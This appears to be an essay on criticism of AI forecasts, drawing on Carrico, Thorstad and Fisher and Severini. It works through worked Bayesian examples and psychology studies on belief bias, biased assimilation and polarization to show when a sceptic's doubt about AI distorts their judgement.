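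It is also hard to separate describing the present from predicting the future. When Carrico (2015) described futurology as marketing in *Anti-Futurological Critique in a Nutshell*, a reader replied that Carrico made predictions too. Carrico had recently written that "the Big Database" was always framing people for eventual prosecution. He answered that this was not a prediction, because it described a present state of affairs whose implications matter to people now. An advocate could defend a chart of AI's test results in the same way.

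### Did Carrico keep feasibility out of it?

Carrico said that he judged talk about AI without judging whether AI is feasible. In October 2007 he wrote on Amor Mundi that his critique was "not finally a critique about technology". In *Superlative Strategery*, Carrico (2009) told an advocate that "This isn't a question of 'predictions'" and that the proper questions were literary, psychological and ethnographic.

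But Carrico had also written on Amor Mundi in September 2007 that superlative outcomes were "not achievable at all". This was partly true by definition, since he used "superlative" for outcomes that transcend the human condition, and no machine could bring those about. The people he was criticising often expected something less. Utilitarian said in the last of the ten points on the blog that a machine that rapidly improves itself just didn't seem transcendental. Carrico was replying to those points when he put the probability of two routes to AI close to zero and refused to discuss timing until advocates could say what "intelligent" meant.

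The Existenz essay has the same problem. In it Carrico says that AI's champions have always been wrong to expect it soon, and that the brain is much more like a gland than a computer. He also says that Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is no more likely to produce a superintelligent AI any time soon than a growing pile of sand. He was right that more transistors wouldn't be enough. But researchers combined them with new training methods and enormous amounts of data, and have come far closer to human-level AI than his comparison implies.

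In 2009 Carrico relied on feasibility less openly, arguing that advocates were making "extraordinary claims" and so had to convince sceptics. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, explains that an extraordinary claim is an implausible one, meaning that it has a low prior probability. If Carrico meant the phrase in this sense, he was demanding more evidence from advocates because he already thought AI unlikely. That may be a perfectly good reason, but it depends on a judgement about feasibility instead of setting the question aside.

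His explanation of advocates' belief has a similar weakness. He asked why superintelligence seems so plausible to people who are personally invested in it and looked for the answer in their desires, but he attributed his own doubts to respect for scientific consensus. Bloor's principle would require him to consider both desires and evidence when explaining either side's views.

### Which criticisms depend on feasibility?

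None of this shows that Carrico's criticisms were wrong, because many of them don't depend on a view about feasibility. The table sorts seven common criticisms, using the example of the fictional computer scientist who gives human-level AI a 2% chance within 20 years.

| Criticism | What she might write about the group | Does it depend on feasibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined terms | It never says what it means by "intelligence". | No |
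| Invalid inference | Its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. | No |
| Deference to leaders | Members repeat the founder's forecasts unchecked. | Very little |
| Overconfidence | It is surer than its evidence allows. | Partly |
| Effects on present politics | Its warnings distract legislators from today's software. | The effect doesn't, but whether it is harmful often does |
| Misplaced priority | Its members should work on something else. | Yes |
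| Wasted money | Its donors are paying for nothing. | Yes |

Carrico's demand for a definition of "intelligent" was fair, and an advocate who thinks AI is a year away has as much reason to make it as he had. Thorstad illustrates the problem with the number of transistors in the best circuits, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent, and it isn't clear what that would mean. But a vague word can still have clear cases, so people don't need to agree on a theory of intelligence to discuss when AI will do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.

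**Invalid inference.** Carrico quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt's complaint that the strategists who advised governments during the Cold War would introduce a hypothesis, then a few paragraphs later treat it as a fact and derive further "facts" from it. Anyone can check a text for this error, whatever they think of its subject.

Thorstad finds more technical faults in an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers claims that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, so each generation of AI could design a better one. His evidence is that the computing pioneer Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were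 still available, so it can't show that the pattern will last. He also objects that the argument confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. Someone who firmly expects machines to improve themselves rapidly can accept both objections and look for a better argument.

**Deference to leaders.** On Amor Mundi, jimf quoted a definition of a cult as a group whose leader cannot be challenged and is considered infallible. Utilitarian replied that nine prominent figures, among them Bostrom, Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky, criticised one another's ideas substantially, but granted that three of the nine had too many uncritical fans. A patient reader of mailing lists could check both claims. The feasibility of AI matters only slightly here, in that deferring to someone is less of a fault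 if that person has usually been right.

Some claims are overconfident on almost any view of AI. In the same thread, jimf quoted Ben Goertzel's estimate that $5 million would be enough to create the Singularity from his existing software. Even Utilitarian called such statements ridiculous. Fisher and Severini describe a subtler case. In 1983 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge claimed to be surer that the Singularity would happen than of how, and said that the technical process was "not important". A critic can fairly ask where that certainty came from. But if an advocate says 60% and the critic thinks the evidence supports 2%, the critic can't show that 60% is too high without discussing the evidence about AI.

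**Effects on present politics.** The media scholar Schneider, in *Shells and peripherals*, thinks that talk about AI offers technology as a replacement for failed politics. On this account, politicians haven't solved the climate crisis, so people hope that power-hungry data centres will somehow solve it. They then feel they no longer have to do the work of governing together, get worse at it and rely on technology even more. Researchers could test this by comparing how much political work people do before and after they come to expect a technical solution. The amount of harm depends on how much AI ends up helping, since giving up on climate policy would be a disaster if AI were no help but a smaller mistake if it helped a lot.

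### Priorities and money

Bracketing fails completely for the last two criticisms in the table. Suppose a donor can pay for a vaccination programme that will certainly do 100 units of good, or for preparations that will do 4,000 units of good if human-level AI arrives within 20 years and none if it doesn't. At the computer scientist's 2%, the preparations are worth 80 units on average, so she calls them a waste. At 60% they are worth 2,400, so a member of the group calls them a bargain. Both have done the sum correctly. The donor should choose the preparations if the true chance is above 2.5%, and close reading can't show whether it is.

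Some waste is easy to see without a forecast, such as a group spending its whole research budget on parties. But critics who complain of waste usually mean that the cause itself isn't worth the money. On Amor Mundi, Carrico accused Singularitarians of hoping to divert budgets from more urgent needs and of using a "5% risk" to justify passing round the collection plate. He also said he didn't entirely discount the 5%, although he thought they had made it up. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the risk of a catastrophe really were 5%, preparing for it might be one of the more urgent needs.

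Utilitarian illustrated the general problem in the comments on Amor Mundi. Someone who must choose between saving five-year-olds and saving 50-year-olds needs to know how long each group will live. If there is a substantial chance that medicine will let today's children, but not today's 50-year-olds, live for a thousand years, that is a reason to favour the children. Carrico replied that he had nothing against models or foresight, provided that they grew out of present struggles, used many scenarios and respected the variety of people affected. That is sensible advice on how to make a model, but someone facing such a choice still needs one.

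Thorstad is more direct about this. He begins from a panel of AI researchers who complained that people dwelt on radical long-term outcomes and overlooked nearer opportunities and problems. This is a criticism of priorities, and he supports it by arguing that the radical outcomes are unlikely. He then works out what should change if he is right:

- People who hope to live on as digital copies have less reason to pay now for freezing their bodies or scanning their brains.
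- Agreements that would make AI companies share enormous profits remain worthwhile, but are less urgent.
- Some work on preventing an AI catastrophe could wait for later generations, who will know more and be richer. Work done too early may also be useless, as safety methods for the rule-based programs of the past might be for today's systems.

### Would it follow if AI came by 2035?

A critic who doubts that AI is near can still test much of what advocates say by granting the forecast for the sake of argument. Suppose the group writes that human-level AI will arrive by 2035, that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else, and that the government should therefore race to build it. The computer scientist can assess this in three steps:

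1. She writes the forecast as an assumption: "if human-level AI came by 2035".
2. She asks what else has to be true for the conclusion to follow. The first builder would have to keep its lead, it would have to be able to control what it built, and a race would have to be safer than an agreement not to race.
3. She reports whether the group has supported these further premises, and states separately how likely she thinks the assumption is.

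She doesn't use her 2% estimate until the end, so someone whose estimate was 60% could follow the same steps and find the same gaps. As Thorstad points out, even Bostrom acknowledges that rivals have more time to compete for power if superintelligence emerges slowly. The group's conclusion therefore depends on how fast AI improves after it arrives, as well as on when it arrives.

Judging an argument about AI should be kept separate from judging whether AI is feasible. Suppose two people agree that one builder can dominate only if human-level AI arrives by 2035, and that the chance of domination is 10% if it does. If one of them gives arrival by then a 2% chance and the other gives it 60%, they put the overall chance of domination at 0.2% and 6% respectively. Their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 30, even though they agree entirely about the argument.

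Carrico sometimes reasoned like this himself. In his 29 October post on Amor Mundi, he told Singularitarians that if they were serious about hostile AI, they would campaign against secret military budgets and for international controls on automated weapons, since armies and corporations were most likely to build it. This is one of his better arguments, because an advocate can't answer it by saying AI is coming soon.

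In the same post he made fun of Anissimov's reasoning by writing "if" sixteen times in a row. The joke has a serious point, since a story with five steps, each with a 50% chance given the steps before it, has only about a 3% chance of coming true. But someone who laughs at the number of ifs hasn't estimated the probability of each step. Even a 3% chance might have justified some preparation in 2007.

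Granting an assumption can also hide difficulties. The writer Peter Frase imagines a future of total automation and calls his work "social science fiction" to distinguish it from prediction. A reviewer in boundary 2 online complains that this lets Frase avoid debates about whether AI is feasible and whether machines are really displacing workers, as well as the question of where a fully automated economy would get its energy and materials. The last objection is strong even if one grants the AI, because an energy shortage would change life with AI. So a critic who grants "human-level AI by 2035" should also ask what it costs to run and who can afford it.

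### Arguing about feasibility openly

Critics can also argue openly about feasibility instead of setting it aside. Thorstad's paper is a good example, partly because he is precise about what he doubts. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts the singularity hypothesis, according to which AI would then improve itself faster and faster until it was far more intelligent than any person.

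The most mathematical version of the hypothesis is Bostrom's. In it, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve:

rate of growth = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

An AI that improves itself might apply effort in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If improvement stays equally hard, growth is then proportional to *I*, and so exponential. If improvement gets easier as the AI gets smarter, so that recalcitrance (the difficulty of improvement) is 1/*I*, growth is proportional to *I*², and intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time. In Bostrom's model, it rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

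Almost everything therefore depends on whether improvement gets easier. Bostrom's evidence was that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies by citing economists who found that keeping Moore's Law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so improvement had been getting harder. He adds that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. For example, if nine-tenths of a program's work can be made instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the program becomes only ten times faster.

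Another of his arguments is weaker. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, and infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. But every 400 points of chess rating multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Whether progress looks slow depends on whether one measures intelligence by ratings or by odds.

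AI has also advanced quickly since Thorstad wrote. His main point still holds, because he never denied that AI could improve fast for a while, only that anyone had shown this would continue through many rounds of self-improvement. But the recent progress is a reason to reconsider how much weight his examples from drug research and farming deserve. Advocates can argue with him about all of this because he has stated what he doubts and why.

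### Disagreement about technological change

Fisher and Severini think most of the dispute comes from a deeper disagreement about how technology changes over history, rather than from evidence about AI. Their best example is the long argument between Kurzweil and Modis, who used much of the same data. Kurzweil accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-curve, but he believes a new technology then takes over, so the whole series keeps rising exponentially. Modis thinks the series is itself the middle of one larger S-curve. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so past data can't easily settle the matter.

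They describe three possible futures, in which innovations appear faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up, at the same rate, or more slowly. The last is stagnation, and there is some evidence for it. By one estimate, research productivity halves about every 13 years. They think anyone who says human-level AI is near has to show, among other things, that technology will keep progressing exponentially.

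This is too much to require of a forecast of human-level AI within ten years. Such a forecast needs progress to continue for ten years, and it can be right even if progress then levels off. In his paper, Thorstad grants AI close to human level but still rejects endless acceleration. Fisher and Severini also say that the questions underlying the dispute, such as whether intelligence is possible without biology, may never be fully answerable, but parts of them already have answers. They quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that when there is no good information about the right outcome, AI learns mostly from how people act and so won't do better than they do. AI has already done better than people where success is easy to measure. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned first from human games of Go and then by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of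 the world's best players.

They are more convincing about why the two sides talk past each other. Carrico believes that there is no such thing as technology in general, only particular tools whose fate depends on funding, regulation and political struggle. The word "inevitable" is bound to look like rhetoric to someone who believes this. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, writes as if technology had a momentum of its own, and to someone with that view, Carrico's politics can seem irrelevant. Carrico's view of technology therefore affects both how he reads advocates and how likely he thinks AI is, and it would still affect his reading if he never mentioned feasibility.

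Fisher and Severini also point out that belief in AI can help bring it about. Companies and states that expect human-level AI want to be first, so they spend more and hurry. Fisher and Severini argue that if AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Belief in a saint's healing powers is different, because it may bring money to a town but doesn't make the powers any more real. A critic who studies how talk about AI affects budgets is therefore studying one of the things that determine when AI arrives.

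## When does doubt about AI's prospects distort a critic's judgement?

Someone who thinks a forecast is almost certainly wrong has a reason to trust the forecaster less. Doubt distorts a critic's judgement when she lets it influence her view of something it has no bearing on, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises, or when she counts it twice. Experiments on topics other than AI show that people on both sides of an argument make such mistakes, though some of what looks like bias may be reasonable.

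### How much should a low estimate lower trust?

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The computer scientist at 2% can use it to work out how likely the group is to be reliable, given that it endorses near-term AI:

P(reliable | endorses) = P(endorses | reliable) × P(reliable) ÷ P(endorses)

Suppose a reliable group would say that human-level AI is near with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. An unreliable group would say so with probability 0.5 either way. Before hearing the group's view, the critic thinks it is as likely to be reliable as not. If she imagines 1,000 situations like her own, they divide as follows.

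| Situation | Number out of 1,000 | Number in which the group endorses near-term AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable group, AI coming | 10 | 8 |
| Reliable group, AI not coming | 490 | 49 |
| Unreliable group, AI coming | 10 | 5 |
| Unreliable group, AI not coming | 490 | 245 |

The group endorses near-term AI in 307 situations and is reliable in 57 of them, so the critic's trust in it should fall from 0.5 to about 0.19. Someone who initially gave near-term AI a 50% chance should end up with trust of about 0.47, and someone who gave it a 90% chance should end up at about 0.59. The critic trusts the group much less than the enthusiast does, but neither has made a mistake, because all three people heard the same endorsement and followed the same rule.

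The result depends on what she thinks unreliable groups are like. If she thought they mostly repeat conventional opinion, and so would endorse an unconventional forecast only 5% of the time, the same endorsement would raise her trust to about 0.70. The result also depends on her 2%, so if she arrived at that figure by ignoring evidence about AI, her low trust in the group is unjustified too, even if her arithmetic is correct.

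She has used only the group's conclusion so far, so her trust should change again when she reads its arguments. Suppose she finds careful analysis of a kind that reliable groups produce eight times as often as unreliable ones. That should raise her trust from 0.19 to about 0.65, and if she stays at 0.19, she is judging the group only by its forecast.

Two people who trust the group equally can also reasonably make different decisions about it. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) gives a formula for how probable a claim must be before someone should accept it: the harm from wrongly accepting it, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from wrongly rejecting it. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If ignoring a reliable group would be four times as bad as listening to an unreliable one, the threshold is 0.2. A reader whose trust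 is 0.47 should listen to the group in the second case but not in the first. But MacCoun points out that the harm from a mistake can't justify a different view of how strong the evidence is.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The endorsement should also raise the critic's estimate of the chance that AI is coming from 2% to about 4.2%, because AI is coming in 13 of the 307 situations in which the group gives that endorsement.

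Suppose she does this in two stages instead. She first lowers her trust in the group to 0.19 because of its endorsement. Then she returns to her original 2% and updates it on the same endorsement, using the lowered trust, which raises it to only about 2.6%.

This is a mistake because the 4.2% already allows for her low trust. If the group is reliable, its endorsement should raise her estimate to about 14%, since AI is coming in 8 of those 57 situations. If it is unreliable, her estimate should stay at 2%. Weighting these figures by 19% and 81% gives 4.2%. When she puts the 0.19 back into the calculation as if it had been her trust from the start, she counts the endorsement twice, first as a reason to distrust the group and then as evidence about AI, weakened by that distrust. If she repeated this step, her trust would fall to about 0.05 and her estimate to 2.1%. If she kept repeating it,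 her estimate would return to 2%, where it was before the endorsement.

In effect, the critic is saying that these people must be cranks because AI isn't coming, and that their forecast hardly counts because they are cranks. The 2.6% would be correct if she had already put the group's reliability at 0.19 for some other reason, such as having caught it misquoting its sources. So one can't tell whether she has double counted from her final number alone, without knowing why she distrusts the group.

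Advocates can make the same mistake. Suppose an advocate gives near-term human-level AI a 90% chance and hears a group of sceptics deny that it is coming. Reliable sceptics would deny it with probability 0.8 if it isn't coming and 0.1 if it is. In other respects, the group is like the one in the first example. The advocate should drop to about 81%. If he first lowers his estimate of the sceptics' reliability because they disagree with him, and then uses that lower estimate to update on the same denial, he drops only to about 86%.

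Someone who believes AI is near can also double count evidence for his own side. He decides that a group has good judgement because it thinks AI is near, then uses that good judgement as a reason to trust the group's view that AI is near. If he starts out 90% confident, this hardly matters, since the group's endorsement should raise his confidence to 95.1% and double counting raises it to 95.9%. It matters more if he does it with every group he reads.

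### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on whether it is believable. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) tested whether people judge the two separately. They gave 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic four passages each, written like short news articles, and asked whether a conclusion followed if everything in the passage was true.

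One argument has the premises that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, and it concludes that some addictive things aren't cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. The premises do imply that some cigarettes aren't addictive, which few people believe. The table shows the share of students who accepted each kind of argument.

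| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

The students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises. When the conclusions were unbelievable, the students wrongly rejected about half of the valid arguments, but they were much better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Psychologists call the general tendency belief bias.

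Evans and his co-authors ran two more experiments to rule out other explanations. In one, 64 students were right 87% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 48% when they conflicted. Reading a full article rather than only the premises made no difference. In the other, 32 students were told twice to answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically, but they still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 6% of those with unbelievable ones. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found the effect again in 157 people, who were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted.

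If the same is true of arguments about AI, doubters will reject some valid arguments for near-term AI, and believers will accept some invalid ones. But the students were judging conclusions that were obviously true or obviously false, and had little reason to care about them. Psychologists also disagree about the cause. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is that people check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable, in which case doubt would lead critics to check arguments for near-term AI. The other is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily.

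Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, question the sharp contrast between logic and belief, which they point out is unnecessary in theories that treat reasoning as a matter of probability. Such theories allow a critic to use her doubt about a conclusion to judge the premises. The premises of a valid argument can't all be true unless its conclusion is, so together they can't be more probable than the conclusion. If she gives near-term human-level AI a 2% chance, she must give the premises of any valid argument for it at most a 2% chance of all being true. With four independent premises, she could still give each of them about 38%. Her doubt therefore entitles her to say that the premises are probably not all true, even before she knows which is false, but not that the conclusion fails to follow from them.

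### Rating studies by their results

Most arguments about AI rely on evidence as well as logic, and people also judge evidence by whether they like the result. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 journal reviewers to assess manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers agreed poorly with one another and were strongly biased against results that contradicted their views.

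Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment in 1979. Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated it, describe the design. The three psychologists surveyed 151 Stanford students about capital punishment and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deterred murder and one suggesting that it didn't. One study compared neighbouring states and the other compared murder rates before and after a change in the law. Half the students read versions with the methods swapped, so neither method always went with the same result.

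The students rated how well the researchers had done each study, from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that favoured deterrence 1.5 and the other one −1.6. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. MacCoun quotes one supporter who praised the careful choice of states when the comparison favoured deterrence, and another who found too many flaws in the choice when the comparison did not. This tendency to rate evidence higher when it agrees with one's beliefs is called biased assimilation.

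Lord, Ross and Lepper thought it could be reasonable to give more credit to a study whose result matched what one already had good reason to believe, so they didn't condemn the ratings themselves. In a passage that MacCoun quotes, they said the students' "sin" was to use the evidence to strengthen the belief that had biased their reading of it. The same mistake left the computer scientist at 2.6% instead of 4.2%.

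More surprisingly, they also reported that after reading both studies, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they had become less favourable, by 1.7 points. Mixed evidence seemed to have driven the two groups further apart, an effect psychologists call attitude polarization.

Later work supports the finding about ratings much better than the finding about polarization. Guess and Coppock gave slightly updated versions of the same materials to 50 supporters and 68 opponents. Supporters rated the study that agreed with them 3.24 points higher than the other study, and opponents did the same by 2.81 points. Both groups again said they had moved apart. But the original experiment had no comparison group, because everyone read the same mixture of evidence. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people different amounts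 of evidence for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence.

Asking people how much they have changed is also unreliable. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people assessed essays on controversial subjects, and polarization when they reported their own change. According to MacCoun, neutral readers found no significant polarization in essays the participants wrote themselves. Guess and Coppock say no replication that measured opinions before and after the reading has found polarization, although MacCoun mentions an experiment on Kennedy assassination theories that did. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent.

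An advocate has some reason to suspect that doubters underrate the studies he cites, but much less reason to think that reading those studies makes doubters more stubborn. People can call a study poor and still change their minds a little because of it.

### Scientists who disagree about telepathy

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested advanced graduate students in the sciences instead of undergraduates. He gave them weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them good or bad research. They rated studies higher when the results agreed with the beliefs he had given them, and the effect was larger when the beliefs were strong. Lifelong attachment to the beliefs can't explain this, because the students acquired them during the experiment.

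His other study resembles the dispute about AI more closely. He wrote to 195 parapsychologists, who study alleged psychic abilities, and 131 sceptics, asking each to assess an invented report of a telepathy experiment. The methods described were either good or poor, depending on how the experimenters randomised the trials, separated the sender from the receiver, and kept the judges from knowing the right answers. The results were either positive or negative. About 38% of the parapsychologists (roughly 74 people) and 30% of the sceptics (roughly 39) replied.

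Both groups gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with them. The effect was larger among the sceptics, but ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, notes that the difference between the groups was only marginally significant, with a p-value below 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. The written comments also complicate the idea that doubters make bad judges. Sceptics criticised the well-designed study less than the badly designed one, while parapsychologists criticised both equally. The sceptics therefore paid attention to quality, even though the results influenced their scores.

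It also matters what the scientists thought they were rating. Someone who is nearly certain that telepathy doesn't exist should suspect that a positive experiment has an undetected flaw, just as the computer scientist should lower her trust in the group to 0.19. That suspicion can justify a low score for how likely the result is to be correct, but not for the randomisation method described in the report, which is the same whether the result is positive or negative.

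The general pattern also appears among non-experts and on topics other than telepathy. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people what they expected a study to find before they read it. Those whose expectations matched the findings rated the study's methods more highly.

### Is it wrong to look harder for flaws in opponents' work?

People rate work they disagree with lower partly because they examine it more closely. Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Taber and Lodge found much the same in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, where people argued against the points they disliked about gun control and affirmative action and accepted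 the rest uncritically.

Extra scrutiny of a disliked result can uncover real faults, even if the reason for it is poor. Mahoney's manuscripts accidentally contained a typographical mistake that mattered technically. MacCoun reports that reviewers who disliked the result were significantly more likely to notice the mistake.

Thomas Kelly, whose definition of bias appeared earlier, defended this kind of unequal scrutiny in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). He imagines two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato who hears Socrates argue that the soul is immortal. One reasons that the soul isn't immortal, so the argument must be wrong somewhere, and leaves it at that. The other starts with the same suspicion, but it makes him read the argument very carefully, and he discovers that a word changes meaning halfway through. Neither would have rejected the argument if he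 had begun with an open mind. But only the second has found a reason he can give to someone who believes in immortality, and that reason is as good as if a believer had found it.

Kelly adds that scientists do something similar. They spend far more effort on observations that conflict with an accepted theory than on those that fit it, which seems sensible. Searching for another explanation of awkward data can also change what a person ought to believe. If someone thinks of a plausible alternative that nobody else has noticed, the data support the original explanation less strongly for that person than for the others.

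He is much less tolerant of people who simply give less weight to opposing evidence because they already have an opinion. He rejects even the moderate version that Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted, because it makes a person's final opinion depend on which evidence came first. Double counting has the same fault. Suppose a reader who starts at 50% hears opposite statements from an advocates' group and a sceptics' group of the kinds described earlier, which are equally likely to be reliable. The statements should cancel out and leave the reader at 50%. A reader who double counts each time ends at about 53% if the advocates came first and 47% if the sceptics did. A reader can trust opponents less and still avoid this problem by using each statement only once, which gives 50% in either order.

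Kelly also states a limit to his defence. Someone who looks harder for faults on one side ends up with a biased sample of faults. A person who doesn't know this may be reasonable to believe what the sample suggests, but one who does ought to allow for the bias and become less confident. In *Belief Polarization, Group Polarization, and Bias* (2022), he notes that his earlier argument relied on the best account of the psychology available at the time.

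Suppose the group's publications contain ten serious mistakes and those of its sceptical opponents also contain ten. The computer scientist spends a week on the group's work and an afternoon on the sceptics', and finds eight of the group's mistakes and two of the sceptics'. She is right about all ten she found, and the group should correct its eight. But she would be wrong to conclude that advocates reason four times as badly as sceptics, and checking her individual objections would not reveal that error.

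### When the same evidence should push people apart

In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show that the same evidence can move perfect reasoners' beliefs in opposite directions. In one example, two doctors see that a patient has high cholesterol, which points to one disease if the patient's blood sugar is low and to another if it is high. Doctors who expect different blood sugar levels should then draw opposite conclusions. This can happen only if the evidence depends on something besides the hypothesis. If cholesterol depended only on the disease, and the doctors agreed on how, their beliefs would have to move in the same direction.

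A statement by an AI company could reasonably move two readers in opposite directions. Suppose the head of a company announces that human-level AI is near. A candid boss would say so with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. A boastful one might say so with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.9 if it were false, perhaps because progress had stalled and investors were getting nervous. A reader who initially gives the claim a 60% chance of being true and is sure that the boss is candid should rise to about 86%. One who starts at 10% and is sure that the boss is boastful should fall to about 6%. Neither is biased if they have good reasons for their view of the boss. But if the second reader thinks the boss is boastful only because they believe human-level AI can't be near, they are again counting their doubt twice.

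Jern and his co-authors use the same idea to reinterpret the death penalty experiment. If students assumed that researchers tend to find what they expect, and that most researchers disagreed with them about deterrence, their polarization could have been rational. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, also argue that polarization is consistent with evaluating the evidence without bias. These explanations show only that the students could have been reasonable.

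When people face a problem in which they ought to diverge, they seem to diverge too little. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated an experiment by Jern's team, this time with 314 American adults. Participants diagnosed an imaginary patient with one of four diseases of two types, using tests that were right 70% of the time. In one condition, the two test results should have made everyone more confident in the type they already favoured. About 45% did become more confident, compared with 31% in a control condition where the results favoured neither type. But the average rise in confidence was no larger than in the control condition. The model that best fitted the results was of someone who can keep only two possibilities in mind.

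The defence is further limited because, on standard Bayesian assumptions, people shouldn't be able to predict which way new evidence will move them on average (Dorst 2023). In the first example, the computer scientist has about a 31% chance of hearing an endorsement, which would raise her estimate to 4.2%, and a 69% chance of not hearing one, which would lower it to 1%. The average is the 2% she started with. If she knew that her estimate would fall whatever the group said, it should have been lower already. Dorst argues, however, that predictable shifts can be rational if the evidence is ambiguous, so that it isn't clear how one ought to respond. Much of the evidence about AI is ambiguous, so this exception may apply to some of it.

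The group member who called her review predictable was making a related complaint. But if she already knew that the group expected AI within ten years, her trust in it was 0.19 before she read its publications, so a low opinion afterwards is predictable and isn't a sign of bias. It would be suspicious if her opinion was certain to fall further however good the publications were.

### Signs of distortion

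An objection that doesn't depend on feasibility, such as the computer scientist's complaint about the survey, probably doesn't come from her doubt, or at least not only from it. Her doubt is a reason to think that one of an argument's premises is probably false, so she makes no mistake if she says this and explains which one she suspects. If she calls the argument invalid but can't show where it fails, belief bias is a likely explanation. An experiment that MacCoun describes shows a similar difference. Students who believed that they had tested positive for a dangerous enzyme, which didn't exist, were more than twice as likely to repeat the test as those who tested negative. That may have been sensible, but they also rated the disease as less serious, and a surprising test result is no reason to think that. Similarly, finding a forecast incredible may be a reason to check the figures behind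 it, but not to call the forecasters dishonest.

The computer scientist's opinion of the group's work should also vary with its quality. Koehler's sceptics did this in their comments, though not entirely in their scores. If the group publishes one careful report and one sloppy one, and she describes both in the same terms, she is probably reacting to the forecast they share. She should also have reasons besides that forecast for her low opinion of the group, such as misquotations or failed predictions.

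Advocates and critics can both fail to treat like cases alike. Koehler's survey of sceptics had a response rate of 30%, about the same as the 31% in the survey of AI experts. An advocate who dismisses complaints about the AI survey but quotes Koehler to show that sceptics are biased may well be applying a double standard, and so may a critic who does the opposite.

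## How much should a critic's doubts count against the criticism?

Suppose the computer scientist's low estimate has made her harsher on the group. How much this matters depends on whether readers have to trust her. If she writes that she read all 40 of the group's papers and found no reply to a well-known objection, most readers will have to take her word for it. That is testimony, and bias can make it worthless. If she writes that the group's survey mostly reached people who already took AI seriously, and explains how the pollsters found them, she has given an argument that anyone can check against the survey, however biased she is.

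### Attacking the speaker instead of the argument

When the group member attributed her review to her 2%, he used what philosophers call a circumstantial *ad hominem*, which means responding to a claim by pointing to the speaker's situation, such as an employer, a friendship or another belief. This is a fallacy when the claim comes with an argument, because the argument is equally good or bad whoever offers it. It can be sensible when the claim is testimony. A lawyer who tells a jury that a witness owes the defendant money gives them good reason to be careful about what the witness says he saw.

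A related mistake is the genetic fallacy, judging a belief by how someone came to have it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is no evidence about benzene, but chemists tested the idea and it held up. Origins matter more when a belief has nothing else to support it. If an advocate expects human-level AI in 2035 only because he dreamed it, his forecast is no evidence about when it will arrive, though it may still be right.

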